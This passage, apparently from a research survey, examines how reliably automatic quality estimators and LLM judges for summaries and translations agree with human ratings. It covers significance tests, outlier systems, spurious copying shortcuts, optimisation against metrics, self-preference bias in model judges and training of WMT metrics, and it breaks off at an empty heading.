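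Graham found that a small difference between metrics was statistically significant in the 2004 summarization data while a larger one was not. BLEU, the standard word-overlap metric for translation, had a correlation of 0.797 with a combined human score for content and linguistic quality. One version of ROUGE had a correlation 0.067 lower, and the difference was significant. Another version's correlation was 0.141 lower, but that difference was not significant because BLEU's scores were less similar to that version's scores. The results table for Sum-QE does not include the correlations between its three variants, so readers cannot use it to run the same significance test on them.

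Williams's test can also miss real differences. Deutsch and colleagues made a deliberately worse metric by computing ROUGE-1 on a random part of each summary's words. On *SummEval*, the test almost never identified full ROUGE-1 as better at the system level, which they attribute to ROUGE's modest correlations of about 0.6. In the 2019 translation campaign, the metrics' correlations averaged about 0.9 for German to English, and the test found significant differences in 81 of 231 pairs of metrics. When they lowered all the correlations to average 0.6, the number of significant differences fell to 3.

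They recommend a permutation test instead. It puts both metrics' scores on the same scale, swaps each summary's two scores with probability one half, and recomputes the difference in correlation. If few of the shuffled differences are as large as the real one, the real difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This test detected more of the differences than the others at both levels.

### A few very weak systems

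An outlier is a system much worse or much better than the rest. Outliers can produce a high Pearson correlation even if an estimator cannot rank the other systems at all. Suppose its scores are unrelated to the human ratings for all systems but one, and that one lies d standard deviations from the average of the others on both scales. With n systems in total, the correlation is

r = d²/(n + d²)

For 32 systems and d = 6, this is 0.53. For 8 systems it is 0.82.

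*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reports an extreme case from 2019 involving YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation with its source and needs no reference. Across 22 English-to-German translation systems, YiSi-2's correlation with human ratings was 0.92, but it fell to −0.01 when the two outliers were removed. BLEU's correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.81 on the same systems. An outlier can also lower a correlation. From English to Russian, YiSi-2 gave one poor system a very high score, and removing that system raised the metric's correlation from −0.77 to 0.13.

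To identify outliers, Mathur and colleagues use medians, because outliers distort the mean and the standard deviation. For human scores s, they compute

MAD = 1.483 × median(|s − median(s)|)

and remove any system more than 2.5 MADs from the median. They look only at the human scores. A rule that also looked at the metric's scores could remove the very systems that the metric misjudged. Recognising a terrible system is still useful to someone who wants to catch failures, so it makes sense to report correlations both with and without outliers.

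In the DUC data, the 2006 baseline was an outlier, with an average structure rating roughly 4.6 standard deviations above the average of the other 34 systems. By the formula above, an estimator that only recognised this baseline would reach a correlation of almost 0.4. Sum-QE clearly did more than that, since its rank correlations were at least 0.68, but the baseline may help explain why its Pearson correlations were higher, at 0.73 to 0.89.

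Removing outliers leaves fewer systems, which makes correlations less stable. Mathur and colleagues found that, in groups of four German-to-English systems, BLEU's correlation with human scores was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four. They found no consistent evidence that metrics do worse on better systems. The low correlations that others had reported for the best systems could come from small samples and small differences in quality.

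### Close pairs of systems

Developers usually want an estimator to show whether a small change improved a system, and rarely need it to tell an excellent system from a terrible one. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, surveyed recent papers and found that the average reported gain on a standard news dataset was 0.5 points of ROUGE-1. For pairs of systems whose ROUGE-1 scores differed by less than 0.5 points, they found a Kendall's τ of 0.08 on *SummEval* and 0.0 on REALSumm, compared with 0.45 and 0.73 for all pairs.

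BERTScore, a better metric that compares the words of a summary and a reference by their BERT vectors, had the same problem. Its τ on *SummEval* was 0.77 for all pairs but 0.42 for the closest fifth, equivalent to a drop in pairwise accuracy from about 88% to 71%.

These figures are uncertain. Sixteen systems form 120 pairs, so the closest fifth contains only 24, and a τ of 0.08 means ROUGE ordered about 13 of them correctly. The human ranking is also unreliable for similar systems. When Deutsch and colleagues repeatedly drew random sets of 100 articles and ranked the systems by the human ratings for each set, the τ between two rankings was only about 0.80 to 0.85. They suggest that new annotation projects have people compare similar systems directly.

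No one has published a close-pair test of Sum-QE, but it could have a similar weakness despite its overall accuracy. The variant that did best on structure in the 2007 data misordered about 53 of 496 pairs. If all of these were among the closest fifth of pairs, its accuracy there would be slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

One inexpensive improvement is to run the automatic metric on more texts than people have rated. The news dataset behind SummEval has 11,490 test articles, but people rated summaries for only 100 of them. Averaging the metric's scores over all the articles narrowed the confidence intervals for its correlations with human ratings by 51% on SummEval and 16% on REALSumm. Prediction-powered evaluation also combines many automatic scores with a few human ratings, but it estimates the quality of the systems themselves. In DUC, assessors had already rated every system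 summary, so there were no unrated summaries to add.

### Getting more out of the rated texts

Sum-QE's shared designs use multi-task training, which gets five labels from each DUC summary, though these overlap heavily and so provide less information than labels on five different summaries. Averaged over all questions and years, Sum-QE's rank correlation was 0.76 with separate models, 0.76 with a shared BERT and one regressor, and 0.77 with a shared BERT and five regressors. The recurrent network that Xenouleas and colleagues trained for comparison improved more, from 0.36 with separate models to 0.43 and 0.40 with the shared designs. BERT probably gained less because pre-training had already provided most of what it could learn from the extra labels.

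Synthetic data can provide far more training examples. SueNes and REFeREE were trained on damaged or otherwise constructed texts, and researchers have since used models to label real summaries. One such collection has 1.4 million summaries, which a model labeled for whether the source supports them. However, a model that learns from another model's labels can also learn the other model's mistakes. Synthetic data also cannot replace human ratings in a test, so it does not narrow the system-level intervals.

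### A corpus of 96,645 rated summaries

The largest effort to collect more human ratings came from Google. *SEAHORSE* (2023) describes 96,645 rated summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, about 20 times as many as in the three DUC years together. The source texts are news articles and how-to guides from four existing datasets. Full-time raters, whom the project trained on examples with known answers, answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to six questions:

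- Is the summary comprehensible? If not, the rater skips the other questions.
- Is it free of unnecessary repetition?
- Is it grammatical?
- Does the source support all of its information (attribution)?
- Does it capture the main ideas?
- Is it concise?

Raters saw only the summary for the first three questions, as in DUC, and the source text as well for the rest.

However, there are only nine systems, counting the human reference summaries as one. Three work only in English, so the other five languages have five automatic systems each. The researchers chose systems of widely different quality, including two that they stopped training after 250 steps. Raters found only 71% of the summaries from one of these two comprehensible, while most of the other systems scored 96% or more. This variety gives an estimator many kinds of errors to learn from, but it also makes the systems easy to tell apart.

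For each question, the researchers fine-tuned a separate mT5 model, a multilingual language model with 13 billion weights, on the source text and summary. The table gives the results on summaries of new articles. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random "yes" summary above a random "no" summary, so guessing gives 0.5. The last column shows how well human raters agreed with one another.

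| Question | Correlation | AUC | Agreement between raters (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensible | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| No repetition | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Grammar | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| Attribution | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Main ideas | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Conciseness | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

The models did best where raters agreed most and worst where they agreed least. Most summaries had only one rater, so if α is roughly the reliability of one rating, even a perfect estimator's expected correlation with the grammar ratings would be only about √0.35, or 0.59. A smaller version of mT5 with 1.2 billion weights did worse on every question, with a correlation of 0.37 for grammar, so the size of the network mattered as well as the amount of data.

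The test used new articles but the same systems as in training, so a model could gain by recognising the systems. The published share of "yes" answers for each system allows a rough estimate of that gain. If every system contributed the same number of summaries, a model that knew only which system wrote each one would reach a correlation of about 0.5 for repetition and 0.3 for each of the other questions. The fine-tuned models did clearly better, but the margin for grammar is not large.

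Results on outside datasets are therefore more informative. One of these, mFACE, has ratings of news summaries in 45 languages, though its articles come from one of the four datasets that *SEAHORSE* also used. For attribution, the *SEAHORSE* model's correlation across all 45 languages was 0.52, the same as that of a model trained on mFACE. For overall informativeness it was 0.40, against 0.47 for the mFACE-trained model. The comprehensibility model transferred much less well. Its correlation with mFACE's "quality" rating, which asked nearly the same question, was 0.15, though the mFACE-trained model reached only 0.35. The comprehensibility model's AUC was better, at 0.70, so its scores did contain some information.

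The attribution model also did well on 11 English datasets that test whether a source supports a text. On each of the five summarization datasets, it had a higher AUC (0.83 to 0.94) than a strong model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On three dialogue datasets the two models were close, with the attribution model scoring 0.82 to 0.87. None of the outside tests covered repetition or grammar, so the good evidence of transfer is limited to faithfulness to the source.

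### Newer corpora: more kinds of text, few systems

Later collections have added new domains and new summarization models, but each covers few systems. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced MSumBench, which contains 2,250 summaries of 150 documents from six domains, such as medical papers and meetings. Eight systems generated the English summaries and seven generated the Chinese ones. Crowd workers made nearly 199,000 small judgments about the summaries' facts.

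To help the workers, Min and colleagues used language models to generate arguments for and against each summary sentence. The workers' answers had a balanced accuracy of 93% against two experts' labels, compared with 80% for an earlier corpus whose workers had seen a single machine verdict. In that earlier corpus, 95% of the wrong labels matched the machine's suggestion. Machine help can make a large corpus affordable, but it can also introduce the machine's errors into the labels.

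MSumBench also has an extreme outlier. One older model, mT5, scored 12% for faithfulness in English, while the other seven scored between 78% and 89%. By the outlier formula, an estimator that could only separate mT5 from the other systems would have a system-level correlation of 0.98. Min and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting summary-level correlations for the language models they tested as judges. These correlations were between 0.55 and 0.67 for faithfulness in English, though mT5's summaries may have raised them too.

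*LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced PatentSumEval, which contains 180 summaries of 30 patents from six mostly older systems. An estimator built from language models reached a τ of 1.0 for coverage, compared with at most 0.74 for conventional metrics. This must be a system-level result, since no estimator would order 180 summaries perfectly. Six systems form only 15 pairs, so the gap between 1.0 and 0.74 amounts to about two misordered pairs. Two of the other six collections in the comparison contain only one system each, so they cannot support a system-level correlation.

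Ratings of current models do exist. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compares five recent language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human writers on five datasets. Its raters scored coherence as well as content, which makes the data relevant to linguistic quality. The table shows how precisely each collection could establish a correlation of 0.90 across its automatic systems, by Fisher's formula:

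| Collection | Automatic systems | 95% interval around 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| DUC 2005 | 32 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| *SummEval* | 16 | 0.73 to 0.97 |
| *SEAHORSE*, English | 8 | 0.53 to 0.98 |
| *SEAHORSE*, each other language | 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| MSumBench, English | 8 | 0.53 to 0.98 |
| PatentSumEval | 6 | 0.33 to 0.99 |
| *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* | 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 |

The formula is crude for so few systems, but the order of magnitude is clear. Such a corpus can be used for training and for summary-level tests, but it provides little evidence of whether an estimator ranks systems well.

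Researchers also continue to reuse summaries from old systems. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) compares 17 language models as judges on the *SummEval* summaries, which come from systems dating from 2020 or earlier. A judge's agreement with the experts on these summaries is therefore weak evidence of how well it rates the summaries that people read now.

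## New kinds of system and the shortcuts estimators learn

The DUC assessors rated summaries that consisted mostly of copied sentences, but today's systems write their own. An estimator trained on the old summaries can fail on the new ones because the text looks different and contains faults that no assessor rated. Properties that used to correlate positively with quality may also become unrelated to it, or even correlate negatively.

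For example, Pitler and colleagues found that summaries in the 2006 data with more connectives, such as "but" and "because", had slightly lower ratings for structure. The correlation was −0.06, which was unlikely to be chance with 1,750 summaries. Extracts often separate connectives from their context, but a system that plans its own text can use them correctly, so Pitler and colleagues expected them to become a sign of good writing. An estimator that had learned to lower scores for connectives would then penalise better summaries.

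### An early test on summaries that people wrote

Too few abstractive systems existed in 2010 to test this directly, so Pitler and colleagues used human summaries as a stand-in. NIST's assessors had written four for each topic and rated them on the same five questions. The researchers trained new rankers on the 200 human summaries from 2006 and tested them on the 180 from 2007. The table shows the percentage of pairs of summaries on the same topic that the rankers ordered correctly.

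| Question | Machine extracts, combined ranker | Human summaries, combined ranker | Human summaries, best feature class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | 71.0 | 62.5 | 64.6 (noun phrases) |
| Non-redundancy | 68.6 | 56.9 | 68.6 (pronouns and connectives) |
| Referential clarity | 73.1 | 80.4 | 80.4 (sentence fluency) |
| Focus | 67.4 | 50.9 | 71.9 (language models, sentence fluency) |
| Structure and coherence | 70.7 | 67.0 | 78.4 (language models) |

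For focus, the combined ranker did no better than guessing. Continuity between sentences had been the best feature class for referential clarity, focus and structure on machine extracts, but language models and sentence fluency beat it on all three for human summaries. Pitler and colleagues suggest this is because disorganised extracts vary a lot in continuity, whereas people nearly always put their sentences in a sensible order.

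They nevertheless called the results promising, because the best class for each question usually did better on human summaries than on extracts. This is too optimistic, since nobody knows before the test which class will be best. The test was also very small, because most pairs of human summaries had tied ratings. The published percentages are consistent with only 48 to 88 untied pairs per question. If all nine classes guessed at random on 50 pairs, the best would typically get about 60% right.

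The negative results are also uncertain because the samples were small. An accuracy of 50.9% on focus corresponds to 29 of 57 pairs, with a 95% interval of about 38% to 63%. The 200 summaries may also have been too few to train nine rankers and combine them. Because the experiment trained new rankers, it does not show how a ranker trained on extracts would score human text. It does show that a feature's usefulness depends on who or what wrote the summary.

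### Copied text as a shortcut to faithfulness

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, studied this problem with real abstractive systems. They define a spurious correlate as a property S(x, y) of a source and output that correlates with human ratings H on the evaluation data but not on a carefully constructed test set. An estimator F is spuriously correlated with S if

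- F agrees well with H on the evaluation data but not on the test set, and
- F still correlates with S on the test set.

For example, if an evaluation set for dialogue contains only professionally written replies and ungrammatical nonsense, a grammar checker will seem to measure their quality very well. It will fail once all the replies are grammatical, because it doesn't test whether a reply answers the previous message.

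Durmus and colleagues examined the faithfulness of summaries, which is not one of the five DUC qualities. They suspected that estimators use density as a shortcut, meaning the average length of the passages that a summary copies from its source. Copied text is usually faithful, but density cannot distinguish a faithful summary from an unfaithful one that copies equally long passages.

They compared density with two trained metrics. FactCC is a BERT model trained on artificial errors, made by altering sentences from source articles. DAE checks whether the source supports each grammatical link between words in the summary. It was trained on errors that people had marked, as Goyal and Durrett (2021) describe in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*. The test data were the expert ratings that Fabbri and colleagues had collected for 16 systems. Four of these copied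 whole sentences, and the other 12 were abstractive, including T5, BART and PEGASUS.

On individual summaries, DAE's correlation was 0.38 with the human ratings and 0.76 with density. FactCC's correlations were 0.36 and 0.59. Durmus and colleagues take this as a sign that both metrics may rely on copying. The comparison is not proof by itself, because human ratings contain noise and density does not, which makes a high correlation with density easier to reach. A partial correlation is more informative. It estimates how far F and H still agree among summaries with the same density:

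r(F, H given S) = (r_FH − r_FS · r_SH) / √((1 − r_FS²)(1 − r_SH²))

Density agreed with the human ratings about as well as DAE did. If density's correlation was also 0.38, DAE's partial correlation after controlling for density is only about 0.15. Most of DAE's agreement with the experts could therefore have come from measuring how much text a system copied.

Durmus and colleagues then tested whether each measure could rank systems, both across all pairs of the 16 systems and across pairs within a group they called abstractive and faithful. Systems in this group had a human faithfulness score above 4.5 out of 5 and a density below 30. The group included the best systems of the time.

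| Measure | Correct, all pairs | Correct, abstractive and faithful pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage (share of the summary's words found in the source) | 56.5% | 26.6% |
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |

Across all pairs, density ranked the systems as well as the trained metrics did, but within the abstractive and faithful group, all the measures did worse than guessing.

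Part of that fall comes from restriction of range, because the researchers selected only systems with high human scores. That should pull accuracy towards 50% but not below it. Accuracy below 50% may mean that, in this group, the systems that copied less were more often the more faithful ones. It may also be due to chance, because the group has at most 12 abstractive systems, which form no more than 66 pairs, and those pairs share systems.

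The same paper's results for dialogue are closer to writing quality. Durmus and colleagues compared trained estimators of reply quality with two simple measures, reply length and perplexity. On one of three datasets, a simple combination of the two agreed with human ratings significantly better than any trained estimator did. On the other two, the best simple measure roughly matched the best trained estimator. The scores of one estimator, USL-H, correlated with reply length at 0.51 on one dataset and −0.21 on another, and with human ratings at 0.50 and 0.09 respectively. Any link it had learned between length and quality did not hold across datasets.

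### Training an estimator to ignore the shortcut

Durmus and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcut. They trained a network called Electra on FactCC's artificial errors, with one output that predicted faithfulness and another that predicted density. If L_f and L_d are the errors of these outputs, the density output is trained to reduce L_d, while the shared layers are trained to reduce

L_f − λL_d

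Because of the minus sign, training pushes the shared layers to make density hard to predict. The researchers raised λ gradually from 0 to 1, so the network could learn something about faithfulness before it had to discard information about copying.

The model's correlation with density fell to 0.28. It ordered 85.3% of all pairs correctly and 59.2% of the abstractive and faithful pairs. The same network without the density output reached 77.9% and 27.7%, respectively, so the improvement came from the adversarial training, not Electra.

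An accuracy of 59.2% is still close to guessing, and with so few pairs it may not differ reliably from 50%. The method also removes only the shortcut that its designers name, so a model that can no longer use density might use sentence length or some other property that nobody measured. Because copying is an imperfect sign of faithfulness, removing it could discard useful information, though that did not lower accuracy here. Durmus and colleagues did not test the model on systems outside this set of 16.

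An easier precaution is to report how well simple measures do on the same test, as Durmus and colleagues recommend. Researchers in machine translation have done something similar with "sentinel" metrics, which are deliberately built without information needed to judge a translation. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) includes one that uses only the source sentence, so it gives every translation of that sentence the same score. It ranked 13th under one of four ways of measuring agreement with human ratings and 25th under the other three. The higher rank suggests a flaw in that way of measuring agreement, because the sentinel's scores cannot separate good translations of a sentence from bad ones.

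Useful simple measures for the five DUC qualities would include the number of connectives, whether a summary breaks off mid-sentence, and how much of it is copied from a single article. If Sum-QE's scores agreed with the assessors' ratings no better than these measures did, there would be little reason to trust Sum-QE on newly written text.

### How older findings held up on neural summarizers

Old data can also lead to bad choices when a metric has not been trained on ratings. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020) checked whether conclusions from NIST's 2008 and 2009 campaigns held for 25 neural systems, 11 extractive and 14 abstractive. Crowd workers judged which facts from the reference appeared in each system's summaries of 100 news articles. All eight metrics compared summaries with references, and the ratings covered only content.

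On the NIST data, the best metrics were MoverScore, which compares word vectors, and JS-2, which compares the frequencies of word pairs. On the new data, ROUGE-2 did best overall, and the correlations of MoverScore and JS-2 with human scores for the extractive systems were close to 0.1. Results on the older campaigns were therefore a poor guide to choosing a metric for the new data.

Results also depended on whether the metrics were comparing systems or individual summaries. Metrics usually rank systems better than they rank individual summaries, but for the extractive systems, MoverScore's correlation was 0.05 between systems and 0.74 between summaries of the same article. Besides the type of system, the number of articles and references also changed, from several articles and four references per topic in the NIST task to one of each in the newer task. The study therefore shows that rankings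 of metrics may not carry over, but not how much of the change was due to neural systems.

Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, came closer to isolating the effect of the system. They pooled nine collections of summaries that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful, and grouped the summaries by the generation of the system that wrote them. The oldest systems predated the Transformer, the network design behind BERT and current language models. Next came early Transformer systems, then the best fine-tuned ones, such as BART, PEGASUS and T5. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a metric's accuracy on faithful summaries and its accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing gives 50%. The CNN/Daily Mail summaries copy heavily from the articles, while the XSum summaries are single sentences written mostly in new words.

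| Metric | CNN/Daily Mail: oldest | early Transformer | newest | XSum: oldest | early Transformer | newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 59.7 | 60.1 | 61.6 |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3 | 76.5 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 51.4 | 56.1 |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 64.6 | 67.0 |
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 59.6 | 65.9 |
| ChatGPT, yes or no | 74.3 | 64.5 | 66.2 | 60.1 | 69.2 | 62.6 |

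The average accuracy of the study's nine metrics on CNN/Daily Mail fell from about 73% for the oldest systems to 60% for the newest. Tang and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy on older systems to those systems' obvious errors. They set a separate threshold for each generation of systems, using labelled summaries from that generation. A developer with a new system and no labels could not do this and might see a larger fall.

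QAFactEval and QuestEval both check a summary by generating questions and comparing answers. QAFactEval, the later of the two, was 15 points better on the oldest systems and 2 points worse on the newest. About 73% of the labelled CNN/Daily Mail summaries came from the oldest systems, so an average over the whole collection would have shown a large improvement that did not hold for the newest systems.

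XSum showed no such decline. The metrics were poor throughout, with an average accuracy of about 58% for the oldest systems and 60% for the newest. Even the oldest systems wrote abstractive summaries for XSum, and these were never easy to check, unlike the CNN/Daily Mail ones. A system's age may therefore matter less than how far its wording departs from the source and how obvious its errors are.

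Tang and colleagues also looked for changes in the types of error. On CNN/Daily Mail, errors that add information missing from the source made up about half of the total and became slightly less common in newer systems. On XSum, they stayed at about 70%. These trends are uncertain because annotators classified errors differently. Two collections included labels for the same XSum summaries, but the mixes of errors were very different.

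The type of error matters most for estimators trained on artificially corrupted text. Goyal and Durrett found that common sets of simple synthetic errors did not resemble those abstractive systems made on XSum, and that detailed human labels were more effective for training. An estimator trained on deleted words or swapped names may work well until systems stop making such crude mistakes.

### Tests on summaries by large language models

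Newer metrics have reduced this dependence on surface features but not removed it. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, trained a small classifier to predict human faithfulness labels from surface features such as word overlap. They called a summary easy if the classifier was confidently right and hard if it was confidently wrong. All six metrics they tested did worse on hard summaries, including summaries written by language models. Some summaries may count as hard only because their human labels are wrong, so the drop probably overstates the metrics' weakness.

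Their experiments with edited summaries avoid that problem. They appended phrases with no factual content, such as "the document discusses". This raised the scores from several specialised metrics by 0.1 to 0.15 points on average, about as much as correcting a factual error did. In one example, which they describe as cherry-picked, the score for a statement that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49.

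GPT-4o-mini, a prompted language model, hardly responded to such phrases, but it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia articles altered to contain false claims and had it score summaries on agreement with the source. A summary that repeated the article's false claim should have scored higher than a true but unsupported one, but the unsupported summary scored higher in 3.1% of cases. With unaltered articles, this happened in only 0.2% of cases.

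Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, found a similar dependence on wording in five evaluators, including GPT-4 Turbo. In summarization, the evaluators detected only about half of the unsupported claims that shared many word pairs with the source. They also tended to reject supported claims that were worded very differently from the source. This is the same copying shortcut in newer and larger models, and it penalises systems for paraphrasing.

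These errors affected estimates for whole systems. On one set of interview summaries, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported sentences by up to 12.9 percentage points and the share of summaries with at least one such sentence by up to 29.8 points. Other evaluators with similar accuracy overestimated the error rates on the same data. Godbole and Jia recommend checking a metric against human labels for each new domain and system, and found that adjusting its threshold on a small labelled sample consistently reduced this bias. However, no evaluator reversed the order of two systems that differed significantly in the human labels.

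Neither team tested Sum-QE or another estimator of the five DUC qualities. The closest recent evidence on linguistic quality comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who compared 14 metrics on seven collections and found that metrics trained to check facts in news did not generalise to specialised domains or to linguistic quality. *References Matter* (2025) reports that reference-based metrics agreed less with human ratings on summaries by language models than on summaries by the older *SummEval* systems, and suggests that the higher quality of the newer summaries is one reason.

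The relationship between good writing and overall quality has also changed. In the DUC data, human writers beat the systems on both content and structure. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* reports that raters now score GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 above human writers for coherence, by 0.13 to 0.25 points out of 5, but below them for informativeness and faithfulness. In overall rankings, the human summary beat each of five models in 66% to 90% of comparisons. An accurate coherence estimator would therefore rank these two models above the human writers, which would mislead a developer who used it to judge overall quality.

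The models' writing also differs from human writing in ways that an estimator could learn. Their summaries use a less varied vocabulary and simpler sentences, and follow the order of the source more closely. If ratings of coherence come mainly from such text, a trained estimator might use simple sentences as a sign of good structure and underrate a well-organised summary with more complex ones.

### One model judging another

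Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that the problem goes deeper than poor training data. A system that translates or summarizes a source x can be described as a function θ(x, y) that scores possible outputs, together with a search for the best one:

ŷ = argmax θ(x, y) over all texts y

A reference-free metric M(x, y) takes the same inputs and also returns a score, so one could use it to generate text by searching for the output with the highest M. No other system could score higher under M. The "perfect" system according to M is therefore already known, but it is only as good as the metric.

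A metric that compares y with a reference is safer in this respect because the system cannot see the reference when it generates its output.

Deutsch and colleagues tested the argument on three metrics:

- Prism-src scores a translation by its probability under a translation model, so they simply had that model translate.
- COMET-QE learned from human ratings of translations. They generated several candidates with an existing translation system and kept the one with the highest score.
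- QuestEval scores summaries. They built each summary by repeatedly adding the source sentence that raised the score most.

These outputs received the highest scores in every test. From German to English, they averaged 0.478 on COMET-QE, compared with 0.347 for the best competing system. But reference-based metrics often rated the optimised outputs as average or worse. In one example, the German source says that a man is not ill but has a bad hangover ("Kater"). "Kater" also means "tomcat", and the optimised translation says that he has "only one powerful cat". Prism-src gave this translation −0.4 and the correct human translation −1.6, where higher is better.

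Human text generally scored poorly. Nearly all the summarization systems had better QuestEval scores than the reference summaries, and in German-to-English translation only one system scored below the human translations on Prism-src. COMET-QE was less biased against human text, perhaps because its training data included ratings of human translations. This gives some support to training on ratings, as Sum-QE did, though Sum-QE was trained only on automatic summaries.

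Deutsch and colleagues tested whether each metric gives higher scores to systems whose outputs resemble text optimised for that metric. They used the optimised text as a substitute reference and measured how similar other systems' outputs were to it. Across systems, this similarity had an average correlation of 0.95 with Prism-src's scores, 0.92 with COMET-QE's and 0.88 with QuestEval's. Scoring systems with these metrics was therefore roughly equivalent to comparing their outputs with the optimised text.

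This result does not show that the metrics ranked systems wrongly, because resembling the preferred text would be a good sign if that text were excellent. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that Agrawal and colleagues (2021) found no such harm with Prism-src, which did not rank systems too highly when their translations resembled its own. Deutsch and colleagues reply that the bias exists even if it did not distort those rankings. They had no human ratings of the optimised outputs, so their evidence that these outputs are of low quality depends on other automatic metrics.

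The formal argument also applies to a person who rates summaries without a reference, since that person's score is a function of x and y and some text would get the highest score. The danger comes from optimising against a judge that makes mistakes, whether or not it uses a reference. The consequence is stronger for an estimator such as Sum-QE, which computes f(y) without the source, so the highest-scoring text is the same for every topic. A system optimised only for Sum-QE could answer every request with one polished 250-word text on any subject.

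Later work on translation supports the warning about optimisation. In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) found that when developers used a metric to filter training data or choose among outputs, its scores lost correlation with human judgments. Using a different but related metric for the final evaluation did not solve the problem, because its scores on individual outputs were distorted too.

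There is also more direct evidence that language models score similar models too highly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. Each ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions out of eight, even when its answers were among the weakest. The effect varies by model. *Play Favorites* (2025) found a positive bias in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in two weaker Claude models, and a negative bias in Llama 3 8B.

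Excluding a model from judging itself may not be enough. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared nine judges with 39 models and found that all nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. Similar models may also share real strengths. Min and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between how well language models summarized and how well they evaluated summaries. But a judge that shares a system's blind spots will miss the errors that result from them.

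### The case for and against references

Deutsch and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use reference-free metrics to measure progress and should spend the money on human references instead. The obvious objection is that human references are expensive. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, also point out that for some tasks, such as replying in a conversation, a suitable reference is difficult to create. A good reply can take many forms, and a single reference covers only one.

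References can also mislead when there are few of them. *References Matter* finds that the best metric depends on how many references there are. With only one reference, scores from the trained metric BLEURT typically agreed with human ratings less well than ROUGE scores did, and agreement was often only weak to moderate even when comparing whole systems.

The human win rates in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* count against another common objection, that language models now write better summaries than the references do. With newly commissioned summaries, the human advantage in informativeness and faithfulness grew on every dataset. Carefully written references are still a useful standard for content, though less clearly for coherence.

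Deutsch and colleagues are less critical of using estimators for linguistic quality than their paper's title suggests. They accept that a reference has no obvious benefit for judging fluency or faithfulness, and recommend using estimators of these qualities to diagnose problems and flag bad outputs. One use that Xenouleas and colleagues proposed for Sum-QE, warning readers about confusing summaries, fits this advice.

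Their other proposal, choosing the best of several summaries, is already a mild form of optimisation. Suppose an estimator's score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with variances σ² and e². Among candidates chosen for their high scores, the expected share of the advantage that reflects real quality is

σ² / (σ² + e²)

If the errors vary as much as the quality does, half of the apparent improvement is real, so choosing among a few ordinary summaries would still help on average. But a system that searches through thousands of candidates is more likely to find texts unlike any that assessors rated. On those texts, the errors may be much larger and may depend on how the text was produced.

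## What yearly machine translation campaigns show about transfer

Every year at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), systems translate new texts, people rate the translations, and developers test estimators that they trained on earlier years' ratings. Summarization lost this kind of yearly test after 2007. WMT has tested automatic metrics since 2008, and the translation systems now include general-purpose language models. Researchers can therefore use the WMT data to study how well estimators rate output from a new kind of system, which they could not do with the DUC data.

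### How CometKiwi and MetricX learn from past ratings

CometKiwi, from 2022, is a reference-free estimator. It is a pretrained multilingual network, fine-tuned to predict human ratings from the source and the translation together. A related model, COMET-22, also takes a human translation as input. Both were trained on MLQE-PE, a dataset made for quality estimation, and on WMT ratings from 2017 to 2019, which were at least six years old by the 2025 campaign.

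Google updates its estimator, MetricX, more often. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* describes how the 2025 version learned from three kinds of data:

- Direct assessments from 2015 to 2023, in which mostly non-expert raters gave each translation a score from 0 to 100.
- MQM scores from 2020 to 2023. Professional translators mark the errors in a translation, and each minor error generally counts 1 point and each major error 5, so lower is better.
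- A small share of artificial bad translations, such as fluent text unrelated to the source.

Training has two stages. The first uses only direct assessments, standardised to remove differences between strict and lenient raters:

z = (score − average score) / standard deviation

The second stage mixes raw direct assessments and MQM scores in equal parts. The input includes a label for the kind of score to predict and names the languages and, where it matters, the dialect. The developers used the 2024 ratings to choose the best version of the model, so the 2025 campaign tested it on a new year.

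The kind of rating used for training affects accuracy. On English-to-German translations from 2024 with MQM ratings, a version trained only on direct assessments ordered 50.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 54.7% for one trained only on MQM scores and 55.7% for one trained on the two-stage mixture. The difference was much smaller on translations rated with error span annotation (ESA), where expert raters mark errors and then give a score from 0 to 100. On those translations, the three versions reached 54.7%, 54.2% and 55.1%, respectively.

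### Two early warnings

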